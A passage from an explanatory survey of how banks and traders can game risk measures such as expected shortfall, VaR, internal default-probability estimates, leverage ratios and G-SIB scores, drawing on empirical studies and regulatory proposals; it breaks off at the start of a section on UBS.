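As α shrinks, D grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. The trader's distress grows more slowly than D, so α times the distress approaches zero, and the trader's expected utility approaches that of a guaranteed gain of G. Suppose G and L are both $10 million and the trader's distress is the square root of the loss in millions of dollars. The last column shows the same position for a risk manager whose distress is the square of the loss.

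| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 97.5% ES | Trader: chance × square root of loss | Risk manager: chance × square of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $490 million | $10 million | 0.022 | 240 |
| 0.01% | $4.99 billion | $10 million | 0.0071 | 2,490 |
| 0.001% | $49.99 billion | $10 million | 0.0022 | 24,990 |

The trader also has to pay for the gain by selling disaster cover. In each row, the trader starts with nothing and needs a buyer who will pay $10 million for the cover, which is 20 times its expected payout of $0.5 million. For larger gains, the required price approaches 40 times the expected payout. In the theorem, such prices always exist, so the trader can make G as large as they like.

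Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, extend the argument beyond ES. They define a ρ-arbitrage as a position that costs zero or less, has zero or less risk as measured by ρ, and has some chance of a gain. If ρ is coherent, a trader can scale up such a position indefinitely, because its cost and measured risk never rise above zero. They prove that a limit of any size on a coherent measure ρ fails to restrain the worst-case trader, who cares only about average gains and ignores losses, exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

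Whether ES fails therefore depends on the market. If returns are normally distributed and the trader can only combine the assets, a 99% ES limit fails only when the best Sharpe ratio is at least 2.67. The Sharpe ratio is the expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. Armstrong and Brigo call a ratio that high unrealistic over a year or less. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) likewise finds that a capital rule becomes ineffective when the Sharpe ratio is too high. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (2025) derives a similar threshold for traders with S-shaped utility in a wider family of markets that includes the normal case.

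In a complete market, a 97.5% ES limit fails if a dollar paid in some state costs at least 40 times that state's probability. The Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, always contains such states, but with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a one-year horizon, their combined probability is about two in a billion trillion. To gain $1 million within the limit by selling promises to pay in those states, the trader would have to promise trillions of trillions of dollars, and no buyer would believe the promise. The Black–Scholes result, taken literally, therefore has little bearing on real trading desks.

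For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, Armstrong and Brigo found that the effectiveness of expected shortfall (ES) limits depended heavily on the probability model. With some plausible fat-tailed models, including one they fitted to past returns and another they fitted to option prices, ES limits failed even when they covered only a very small part of the tail. Their theory assumes that a trader can deal in unlimited amounts without moving the price, which no real market allows, but a trader can ruin a bank with limited amounts too.

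This is compatible with the favourable result for ES. Embrechts and colleagues ask whether the reported ES is close to the true one when the model is slightly wrong, whereas Armstrong and Brigo ask whether an accurate ES restrains someone who bears little of the loss. In every row of the table above, the true ES is $10 million, and the trader complies with the limit while exposing the bank to a loss of up to $50 billion.

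The two problems can also occur together, since the chance of a very rare loss is the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose the true chance is 0.2 percentage points higher than the model's estimate. The ES of the position in the first row is then $50 million instead of $10 million, and in the last row it is about $4 billion. ES changes continuously with the error, as the robustness result requires, but it changes very steeply when a trader has pushed the loss far into the tail.

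### Limits that restrain such a trader

Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting expected utility instead, using a concave utility function that gives large losses more than proportional weight. The risk manager's column in the table uses such a function. Its figure rises about tenfold each time the trader makes the loss ten times rarer and ten times larger, so the position soon breaches any fixed limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a market with finitely many assets and no price impact, such a limit restrains even the worst-case trader unless the market offers a true arbitrage, a free chance of gain with no chance of loss.

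Expected utility is also a single number, so the theory does not rule out every single-number measure. Under suitable conditions, expected utility is also robust against optimisation. But the manager still needs a probability for the disaster, and a trader who persuades the manager that it is zero will pass this limit too. The regulator would also have to decide how steeply the weight given to a loss should rise with its size, and banks would surely dispute the choice.

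*ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) proposes a Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which stays close to ES but gives up positive homogeneity, so that a large enough multiple of any position that can lose money has positive risk. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) replaces the single number with a requirement that the trader's final wealth be at least as good as a benchmark at every probability level. Without some lower bound on wealth, a trader with S-shaped utility has no best plan, because there is always a worse gamble that the trader prefers. The benchmark can supply that bound, but a regulator must then specify a whole distribution, including the part of the tail it knows least about.

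Another possibility is to keep VaR or ES but enforce the limit throughout trading. Cuoco and colleagues showed that this works for cautious investors. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, test the same approach on a trader who seeks risk when losing. The risk manager continuously calculates the VaR or ES over a short period ahead, assuming the trader's holdings stay the same. If the trader can hold only shares and a safe bond, the limit works if and only if the shares' Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. For a 99% ES over 30 trading days, the threshold is about 7.7, while the shares in their example have a Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

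The limit works because it caps the trader's shareholding. To reproduce the two-level payoff by trading shares, the trader would need an enormous holding whenever the price neared the disaster level shortly before the end, and the cap prevents that. The trader still gambles, taking the largest permitted position after losses, so the size of the limit matters. In one example, a risk-averse manager would prefer no trading once the ES limit exceeded about 130% of the trader's starting capital.

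The protection disappears if the trader can use derivatives, such as options. The trader buys a derivative that comfortably meets the ES limit and, if market moves bring it close to the limit, exchanges it for another that comfortably meets it. This keeps postponing the losses, as gamblers do when they double their stakes. Armstrong and colleagues show that the trader can always stay within the limit and still reach any desired level of utility below the maximum. For desks that trade derivatives, they suggest limits on expected utility or stress tests, which calculate the loss in specified scenarios. Continuous monitoring therefore helps least with complex derivatives, although banks need it most there because complex derivatives make rare, large losses easiest to create.

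### Checking a reported expected shortfall

ES is also harder to backtest than VaR. The supervisor has to estimate the average size of rare losses, not just count exceptions, and only about six of 250 trading days fall in the worst 2.5%.

Armstrong and Brigo summarise a dispute about how well ES can be backtested. Some researchers argue that any backtest of ES is much less reliable than one of VaR, partly because VaR is elicitable and ES alone is not. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score for reporting its true value. Others reply that ES is still testable, and that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable, so a supervisor can score a bank's forecasts of the two together.

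Neither reply helps much with very rare losses. If every trading day a desk takes the bet with a 0.08% chance of losing $1 billion, it has an 82% chance of getting through a year without a loss. The six worst days of such a year would each show a gain of $1 million, so a bank that reported no risk would appear to be right, even though the correct ES is a loss of $31 million.

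## Bank data: risk under-reported by internal models

Some large banks publish both their VaR and their number of exceptions, so outsiders can compare the two. Begley and colleagues searched the quarterly and annual reports of 41 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe and found 16 commercial banks that gave enough detail. Their main data set covers 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) from 2002 to 2013.

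A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter on average. These banks averaged 0.54, which is close to that, but their average combines two calm periods with a crisis. The last column of the table is a rough conversion that assumes losses follow a normal curve.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter | Share of trading days | Reported VaR compared with an accurate one |
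|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 | 0.14% | about 28% too high |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 | 2.4% | about 15% too low |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 | 0.24% | about 21% too high |

In the calm years the banks overstated their VaR. An accurate model has at least one exception in 47% of quarters, but these banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter, so they had one in at most 9% of quarters. This counts against the simplest account of gaming, in which a bank always reports the lowest figure it can defend. For most of the period these banks needed more capital for their trading than an accurate VaR would have required. Begley and colleagues suggest that they wanted to stay well clear of the yellow zone. Fees and gains on trades within the day may also explain part of the gap, because a bank's daily results can include them and they make exceptions rarer.

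The pattern continued after 2013. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected similar data on 17 banks up to 2019 and found about 0.2 exceptions a quarter from 2011 onwards.

An overstated VaR did not make the banks safe. A figure could be too high for the markets of 2006 and still far too low for those of 2008, because the bank had estimated it from calm years. Before the crisis, a supervisor who looked at the exceptions would have seen an excellent record.

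### Incentive or bad luck

Unexpectedly large market moves alone could explain the crisis exceptions. To test whether incentives also contributed, Begley and colleagues compare each bank's equity as a share of its assets at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. A bank had a 29% chance of at least one exception when its equity was lowest relative to its own average, and an 11% chance when its equity was highest.

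They count exceptions rather than looking at VaR itself because VaR also changes when a bank changes its portfolio. A bank short of capital may decide to take more risk, or less, and an honestly reported VaR would rise or fall accordingly, but losses should still exceed it on one day in 100. A change in the number of exceptions therefore points to a change in VaR's accuracy.

Their main regression has this form:

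Exceptions(i, t+1) = β × Equity(i, t) + λ(i) + δ(t) + controls + error

Here i is the bank and t is the quarter. The term λ(i) absorbs anything permanent about a bank, such as the skill of its modellers, and δ(t) absorbs anything that affects all the banks in the same quarter, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The coefficient β then measures whether a bank has unusually many exceptions after its equity has fallen, compared with its own average and with the other banks that quarter.

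Begley and colleagues find that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, roughly from 5.6% of assets to 3.4%, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. Few banks would lose so much equity in an ordinary year, and much of that standard deviation probably reflects lasting differences between banks. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower under-reports its VaR by about 20%. In 2008 the average trading capital charge at these banks was $1.67 billion, about half of what they paid in dividends, so a saving of a fifth would have been about $330 million.

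The relationship was also stronger where banks had more to gain from reporting a low figure. It was concentrated in banks with large trading operations, and it almost doubled after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5% in a quarter, when selling new shares would have been expensive. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman failed, a fall of one standard deviation in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

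None of this fully answers the objection that a bank might lose capital just when its model fails. A bank that had bought many mortgage securities, for example, could lose equity and find its VaR too low in the same months, even if nobody had deliberately understated it. The terms for permanent differences between banks and for market-wide shocks don't remove this problem, because it affects particular banks at particular times.

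Begley and colleagues therefore turn to the boundary between the green and yellow zones, which is at five exceptions in a year. An accurate model produces roughly one exception a quarter, so a bank with three or fewer in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it reports cautiously. A bank with four to eight will probably end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less reason to avoid reporting a low VaR. Banks with three exceptions and banks with four should have models of similar quality. If those with four go on to have far more exceptions in the next quarter, the incentive is a more likely cause than the model.

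Exceptions jumped at the line between three and four past exceptions. Banks with two or three past exceptions averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while banks with four to seven averaged 2.48, almost five times as many. When Begley and colleagues moved the line to other numbers of exceptions, they found no meaningful effect. Low equity was also associated with a larger rise in exceptions above the line than below it.

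This test is clever, but it relies on little data. Only 24 of its 445 observations fall in the yellow group, and only 21 of those are in the narrower comparison. A bank with six past exceptions is also more likely to have a bad model than a bank with two, so a gradual decline in model quality could explain some of the gap.

It is also doubtful whether banks with exactly four past exceptions belong in the yellow group. If its model is accurate, such a bank has a 53% chance of getting through the next 63 days without an exception and staying green. It arguably has more reason to be careful than any other bank.

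The main regression also depends heavily on data from the financial crisis. Without the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the relationship between equity and exceptions is indistinguishable from zero after controlling for differences between banks and quarters. Three banks, UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse, account for more than half of all the exceptions but less than a fifth of the bank-quarters.

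Begley and colleagues have partial replies. The result hardly changes if they drop only 2007, after which banks had time to update their models, and it holds when they control for each bank's recent exceptions. When they estimate the relationship separately for each bank, it has the expected sign for 70% of them. A bank also gains most from under-reporting when capital is scarce, so if banks under-report strategically, the effect should be stronger in a crisis. There is fairly good evidence that weakly capitalised banks reported VaR figures that were too low in 2007 to 2009, but weaker evidence that they did so deliberately.

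### Choosing a looser model

If banks do understate their VaR, they need a method that supervisors will accept, and discretion over volatility estimates may be one. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank had low equity, its reported VaR responded less to the past year's stock market volatility, as one would expect if the bank was using that discretion. The effect is small and only marginally significant, and they could not examine the models directly.

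Mariathasan and colleagues also collected what banks disclosed about three modelling choices. The first is the simulation method. A bank can use Monte Carlo simulation instead of historical simulation. It then estimates volatilities and correlations from past data and generates random scenarios, which can include combinations of market moves that have never occurred.

The second choice is how to calculate VaR for a ten-day holding period. A bank could scale up its one-day VaR, or it could estimate ten-day losses directly, assuming its positions stay the same. The third choice is whether to use more than the required year of past data.

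| Choice | Option with the higher VaR | Difference in VaR | Difference in exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo | 10% higher | 55% fewer |
| Holding period | One-day figure scaled up | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Length of data | More than one year | at least 50% higher | 38% more |

The figures for method and holding period control for permanent differences between banks and for market-wide shocks. The Monte Carlo result is the easiest to believe because a higher VaR should produce fewer exceptions, although the 10% figure is only marginally significant.

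The result for the holding period is harder to interpret. Banks count exceptions against their one-day VaR, so how they calculate a ten-day figure shouldn't affect the count. The 70% drop suggests that the banks or periods differed in some other way. Regulation may be one such difference, because American banks have had to calculate a ten-day VaR explicitly since 2013. Mariathasan and colleagues also infer the method from disclosure, assuming that a bank that publishes only a one-day VaR scales it up.

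The largest difference, the one for length of data, has the weakest support. Only Morgan Stanley changed its length of data during the period, so the estimate essentially compares different banks. The 50% figure is also somewhat low, because a coefficient of 0.52 on the logarithm of VaR implies about 68%. Banks that used more data had more exceptions, whereas a more conservative VaR should produce fewer. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute this to the crisis, when a long record still contained many calm days and so produced too low a VaR. Without 2008 and 2009, the difference in exceptions shrinks to 9% and is no longer significant.

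Mariathasan and colleagues then ask which banks chose the looser options, and find that they were the banks with less equity. Their coefficients imply that if one bank has half the equity ratio of another, it is 14 to 24 percentage points less likely to choose the option with the higher VaR. For simulation method and holding period, the result also holds when they compare a bank with itself at other times. (The introduction to their paper reverses the finding on the holding period, apparently by mistake.)

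They argue that a bank can usually make these choices without triggering a penalty, because it would need an average of 1.25 exceptions a quarter to reach the yellow zone and the banks averaged 0.35. That seems right for calm years but is less convincing in general, since exceptions cluster in crises.

Banks also have innocent reasons to prefer a looser model. Historical simulation is simpler than Monte Carlo, easier to explain to managers and doesn't assume a shape for the loss distribution. Many banks have moved towards it, and fewer than half of those in the sample used Monte Carlo after the financial crisis. A bank with little capital might also have less money to spend on an elaborate model.

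Mariathasan and colleagues also looked for evidence of motive in model changes that need a supervisor's approval. They found 252 of these in the banks' reports, and about 60% of the new models lowered the capital requirement. Low-equity banks were less likely than others to adopt a tighter model, but no more likely to adopt a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues suspect that these banks asked for looser models more often and that supervisors refused, but they have no data on refused applications to test this.

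Banks can also change the models they use to project losses in regulators' stress tests. Mariathasan and colleagues cite *Modeling your stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2020), which found that banks lowered their projected loan losses by changing their models between the European tests of 2014 and 2016. Niepmann and Stebunovs interpreted this as strategic. An outsider can't easily tell whether the new models were better, because the scenarios are hypothetical and there are no exceptions to count.

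### Loans to the same borrower

A VaR model can be tested every trading day, but a forecast of whether a company will default within a year can be tested only once a year, and most companies don't default. A bank could therefore under-report the risk of its lending for a long time before defaults revealed it. Researchers have got around this by comparing the risk that different banks report for the same company.

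Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and had to hold capital in proportion to the result. With a capital requirement of 8%, a $100 million company loan required $8 million of capital at a weight of 100% and $4 million at a weight of 50%. The weight for company loans was a flat 100% under the standard approach, but under the internal ratings-based approach it depended on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default.

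Large German banks that chose the internal approach had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, working paper 2015; Journal of Finance 2022) uses this transition to test for under-reporting. Suppose a company borrows from two such banks. One bank's loan is in an approved portfolio, so a lower estimated probability of default reduces its capital requirement. The other bank's loan is in a portfolio still waiting for approval, so its estimate has no effect on capital. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same company defaults within a year, so any honest difference between their estimates should be unrelated to whether the portfolio has been approved.

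Yet the banks whose capital depended on the estimate reported systematically lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. Across the approved portfolios, their estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, and a 2016 revision of the paper gives the same range. If a bank estimates a 1% chance of default for each of 1,000 companies, it expects 10 defaults, but an error of that size means 15 to 20 companies actually default.

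Banks charged higher interest rates on loans in the approved portfolios, even though they reported less risk on them. If the models had misled everyone in the bank, loan officers would probably have charged less. The higher rates suggest that banks knew about risk they did not report and charged borrowers for it.

Interest rates are imperfect evidence of what a bank believes, though. Behn and colleagues had to derive them from banks' income data because the credit register did not record them. A bank may also charge a higher rate because a loan has less collateral, which affects how much the bank recovers after a default but not the chance of default. It may also charge more because it faces little competition for that customer, an explanation Behn and colleagues take seriously.

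Behn and colleagues base their answer on the shape of the capital formula. The risk weight rises steeply with the probability of default when that probability is low and flattens out when it is high, so slightly lowering the estimate for a safe company reduces required capital much more than doing the same for a risky one. They found under-reporting at all levels of risk, but much more for safe companies. Weak competition might explain high interest rates, but it gives a bank no reason to understate default risk most where doing so reduces required capital most.

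The gap between reported and actual risk was also wider under the advanced version of the internal approach. Under the basic version, banks estimated only the probability of default, and the regulator supplied the other inputs. The advanced version also let them estimate how much they would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at the time.

Behn and colleagues found these results in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, whereas the VaR results rest on a single crisis. Banks moved their portfolios to the new approach in stages, starting with the loans on which they had the most data. Their models for those loans should have been the best, which should, if anything, have worked against the finding. Banks could not pick individual loans for the new approach or move a portfolio back afterwards.

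The banks that adopted internal models had lower capital charges and increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. They lent more to the companies they had rated as safe, whose risk they had understated the most. The low risk figures misinformed the supervisor and also allowed the banks to grow.

### Model error and private information

The German comparison shows that banks reported less risk when their capital requirements depended on it, but not whether banks with less capital did so more, as the incentive explanation predicts. *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) tested this with syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after allowing for permanent differences between banks, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque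 loans. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (2014), found a difference of up to one percentage point in estimated default probability across a bank's portfolio.

Low-capital banks' lower risk estimates probably don't come from knowing their borrowers better, whether through years of lending to them or more frequent talks with their managers. A bank with better information should produce estimates that match loan prices more closely, but Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of low-capital banks explained less of the variation in prices than those of high-capital banks. It is also hard to see why a bank would learn more good news about its borrowers when its own capital is low.

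Private information seems to explain some of the disagreement between lenders. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, uses confidential reports to the Federal Reserve in which banks in a syndicate estimate default probabilities for the same loan. It links the disagreement to differences in credit models and to banks' incentives and private information. Loans on which banks disagreed more for these reasons carried higher interest margins, even after allowing for the features of the loan and the borrower. A gap between two banks' estimates is therefore not evidence of gaming by itself, and the relationship with capital is a better indication.

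Honest error probably explains a good deal too. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared the estimates that nine large American banks gave for the same syndicated loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. If some banks had always understated risk to minimise their capital, they should have stood out. The comparison would not have revealed understatement shared by all the banks, however, and a bank that understated risk only on its most opaque loans, or only in years when it was short of capital, could still look average.

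## Reporting-date data: banks that shrink when they are measured

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets. The calculation uses no default probabilities or volatilities, so a bank can't improve the ratio by choosing a more favorable risk model. The Basel Committee added a minimum leverage ratio to its rules after the 2008 crisis. *The financial sector* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, describes it as a backstop in case the risk models are wrong. But a bank can still raise its ratio by reducing its assets for the day it reports.

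Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, including $20 billion of overnight loans to other financial firms, which it funds entirely by borrowing overnight. On the last day of the quarter it doesn't renew the loans, and it uses the repayments to pay off its own overnight borrowing. The next morning it borrows and lends as before.

| | Ordinary day | Last day of the quarter | Average over 63 trading days |
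|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term loans and securities | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Overnight loans | $20 billion | none | $19.7 billion |
| Total assets | $100 billion | $80 billion | $99.7 billion |
| Capital | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 4.00% | 5.00% | 4.01% |

If the supervisor requires 4.5% and looks only at the last day, the bank passes easily, although it is $500 million short of capital on the other 62 days. The BIS warns that banks may end up meeting the requirement only four times a year. The bank in the example keeps all its long-term loans and goes without overnight borrowing, the kind lenders can withdraw in a panic, for only one day.

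### Repo markets at the end of the quarter

Banks can do this most easily in the repo market. In a repo, a bank sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back later, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The deal amounts to a short loan with the security as collateral. The firm that provides the cash calls the same deal a reverse repo.

Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 of the American tri-party repo market, in which a clearing bank handles the securities for both sides. Dealers owned by non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end, about 10% of the market, and returned soon afterwards. By comparison, the whole market shrank by $76 billion in the turmoil of 2008. Dealers owned by US banks, which borrowed about $780 billion, showed no such marked dip.

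Reporting rules probably explain the difference. US banks reported quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, but the foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures. This division continued under the Basel leverage ratio. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter‑End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported the ratio as of the last day of the quarter, while US and UK banks used averages.

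This makes the market a natural experiment, since similar firms face different rules without a researcher having assigned them. The dealers trade in the same currency on the same days, and many borrow from the same lenders. If lenders ran short of cash at every quarter-end, or clients stopped wanting loans, the American dealers should have shrunk too.

The experiment is imperfect because banks from different countries differ in more than their reporting rules, as Munyan acknowledges. He therefore also compared changes in the same lender's business with different dealers, which removes the effect of the lender's shortage or surplus of cash. Foreign dealers with higher leverage in the previous quarter withdrew more. Similarly, banks with less capital reported lower risk in their VaR and loan estimates.

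Munyan found that before September 2013, money market funds, which lend much of the cash in this market, had about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they could not invest. This surplus suggests that a shortage of cash to lend was not the main cause. Some earlier researchers had blamed such a shortage, because the funds may have to pay out their own investors at quarter-ends.

The BIS provides later evidence from the funds' own reports. After banks began to disclose their Basel leverage ratios in early 2015, the year-end fall in major euro area banks' dollar repos grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion. Swiss banks showed a similar pattern, while the swings at UK and US banks were smaller. Permanent differences between countries can't explain why the year-end falls grew after 2015.

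The effect on the reported ratio was modest, however. The fall at the end of 2017 was about 1.4% of the banks' total exposures, which would lift a leverage ratio of 4% to only about 4.06%. The true effect may be larger, since these figures cover only dollar repos with American money market funds, and a bank close to its minimum may shrink more than average. Banks may also have tax reasons to shrink at the end of the year, so it is hard to say how much of a year-end fall is due to the ratio.

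These quarter-end cutbacks also harm others. A dealer that stops borrowing also stops lending to clients, so a fund that needs cash on the last day of the quarter may struggle to find it. Munyan found that dealers sold large amounts of bonds issued by US housing agencies in the last days of a quarter and bought them back at the start of the next, which affected trading conditions in that market. The BIS reports signs that repo rates become more volatile around quarter-ends, and warns that the strain could spread if a crisis coincided with a reporting date. The Federal Reserve now absorbs some of the disruption, because money market funds can lend it the cash that dealers temporarily decline to borrow.

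A dealer can also make its balance sheet look smaller without lending less. In Federal Reserve (2025) data, dealers increased their centrally cleared lending at quarter-ends in 2023 and 2024, probably to gain from netting. A dealer that borrows $20 billion and lends $20 billion through the same clearing house may be able to report only the difference. American dealers also increased this lending at quarter-ends, even though their leverage ratio uses averages, so other rules or their clients' needs must also matter then.

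### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The BIS findings reminded some readers of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008. American Banker ran a report titled *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*. The comparison is only partly fair, because Lehman's method, known as Repo 105, depended on how it classified its repos.

In an ordinary repo, the borrower promises to buy the security back, so it keeps the security on its balance sheet and records the cash as a debt. Lehman accepted a 5% "haircut", handing over securities worth about 5% more than the cash it received. Munyan explains that Lehman did this so that it could count the deal as a true sale, even though its contract still obliged it to buy the securities back.

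If the bank in the first table used this method, it would hand over $21 billion of securities for $20 billion of cash and use the cash to repay other debts. Its reported assets would fall to $80 billion, including a $1 billion claim for the extra securities, and its leverage ratio would rise to 5%. Yet it would still have to buy the securities back at the agreed price, even if their market value collapsed.

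Munyan found no evidence that the foreign dealers had, like Lehman, committed to buying their assets back, though they tended to do so in the new quarter. Their debts and assets actually fell for a few days. Repo 105 is the more serious case because Lehman's reported leverage was misleading even on the reporting date.

### The surcharge on the largest banks

Year-end figures also determine how much extra capital the world's most important banks need. The Basel Committee designates a bank as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) if its score on 13 indicators is high enough. The indicators include its total exposures, its cross-border business and its derivatives, and most of them are balances on the last day of the financial year. The score adds up the bank's share of each activity in a sample of large banks, with a weight for each indicator:

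score = sum over the indicators of [weight × (bank's amount / sample total)] × 10,000

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 235 and 6% of the sample's derivatives. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67%, so the bank's derivatives contribute about 40 points to its score. If the bank cuts them by a fifth on the last day of the year, its score falls by about 8 points to 227, and it needs $5 billion less capital. The same cut would not lower the capital requirement of a bank with a score of 280.

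The indicator counts the notional amount of a derivative, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. In a $100 million interest rate swap, neither side owes the other $100 million. Banks can often cancel offsetting contracts without much effect on their risk, so the notional amount is easier to reduce than a portfolio of company loans.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied this for the Basel Committee with quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They separated 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold from 55 that were above one or far away. Before the surcharge took effect in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives at year-end by about 5% on the study's measure. The reduction later rose above 20% for the 15 banks near a threshold and stayed about the same for the other 55.

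Naylor and colleagues attribute an extra reduction of 8 percentage points to the surcharge, after allowing for size, business model, capital and country. The 15 banks had €351 trillion of derivatives, so the reduction comes to about €30 trillion a year, or 5% of the world total. This is about half of the year-end fall they observed. The rest has other causes, such as clients doing less business over the holidays, routine cancelling of offsetting contracts, and other rules that use year-end data.

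The size of the effect is uncertain, because there seems to be a mistake in how they define the year-end fall. Their formula is:

fall = [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [0.5 × (Q3 + Q1)]

Q4 is the year-end amount, and Q3 and Q1 are the amounts one quarter earlier and later. The paper describes the result as the proportional fall, but the formula gives twice that. If a bank goes from €100 billion to €90 billion and back to €100 billion, the formula gives 20%, although the fall is 10%. This may just be a misprint, but if the paper used the formula as printed, the €30 trillion should be about €14 trillion.

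Naylor and colleagues treat a bank's distance from a threshold as unrelated to its other reasons for shrinking. But they group banks by scores that year-end cuts have already lowered, so some banks may be just below a threshold because they cut their derivatives. That would still suggest that banks aim for the thresholds, though it makes the estimate harder to interpret. The yearly differences are statistically significant from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021, and the result for repos is only marginally significant.

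GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry associations, told the Committee that its proposed reforms were not based on robust evidence of window dressing. This seems too dismissive, because holidays and taxes do not easily explain why the year-end cuts grew after 2016 mainly among banks near a threshold. Naylor and colleagues also cite a small study of daily repo data by Bassi and colleagues, in which three G-SIBs close to a threshold cut repos in the last four days of the year, but only those that counted towards their score, while three others further away made no cuts.

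Window dressing can change which banks need extra capital. A study by Garcia and colleagues estimates that up to 13 EU banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because they shrank at year-end, and that three avoided G-SIB status. G-SIB scores depend on market shares, so a bank that shrinks on the last day of the year raises the scores of banks that don't.

### Averages instead of snapshots

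The obvious remedy is to average the figures over the year, much as the 1996 VaR rules used a sixty-day average. If the bank with a score of 235 cuts its derivatives by a fifth for ten of 250 trading days, its average falls by 0.8% and its score by about 0.3 points. It would have to maintain the cut all year to lower its score by 8 points, and the lower score on this indicator would then be justified.

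If the score used an average of four quarter-end figures, a bank that shrank only in December would still take 2 points off its score, and one that shrank at every quarter-end would take off all 8. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed yearly averages and favoured daily data for this reason, but asked for views on monthly and quarterly data because daily figures cost more to produce. The measures of payments, underwriting and trading volumes would not change, since banks already report these as totals for the whole year.

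The Basel Committee proposed to start on 1 January 2027, with the assessment for the end of 2026. It now lists the consultation as closed but does not appear to have adopted a final standard. The 2025 assessment, which includes EU and UK banks, still used data for the end of the 2024 financial year (Basel Committee, 2025). For the leverage ratio, the Committee had already asked banks in 2019 to disclose daily averages of their repos and similar transactions alongside the quarter-end figures.

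In March, the US Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed replacing 31 December figures with averages over the year. Banks would use daily figures for items they can easily change, including derivatives and securities held for trading, and monthly figures for some others. On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed would finalise the surcharge rules shortly, but the Fed gave no specific date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). She expected a vote on the broader Basel capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

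The American proposal would also make the steps in the surcharge smaller. If the surcharge rose smoothly by 0.5% for every 100 points, a cut of 8 points would lower the required capital of the bank in the example by $400 million, whatever its score. With the larger steps, the same cut lowers it by $5 billion near a threshold and by nothing elsewhere. A smooth surcharge would leave no bank with an overwhelming reason to get below a particular score, though all banks would still gain a little by lowering theirs.

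Averaging does little about transactions that a bank structures so they don't count. Netting through a clearing house can lower the figure every day, and a deal like Repo 105 could do the same if a bank kept renewing it. A daily average is also likely to use closing balances, so it would miss trading within the day, as VaR does.

The Committee adds that if some indicators use less frequent data, banks may concentrate their window dressing on those. It lists Level 3 assets, which have no reliable market price, among the items that are hard to value daily. A monthly average for these would still let banks do some window dressing, but probably not much, because a bank would have trouble selling such assets and buying them back within a few days.

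## Case reports: UBS, JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Allianz

Investigators examined very large losses at UBS, JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and an American arm of the insurer Allianz. At each firm, a risk figure had made a position look safer than it was, for reasons ranging from misplaced trust in credit ratings to fraud. Investigators in such cases can question staff and read internal documents, so they can sometimes find out who chose a figure and why, whereas researchers who compare many banks have to infer motives from patterns in the data.

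### UBS: hedges that covered only small losses

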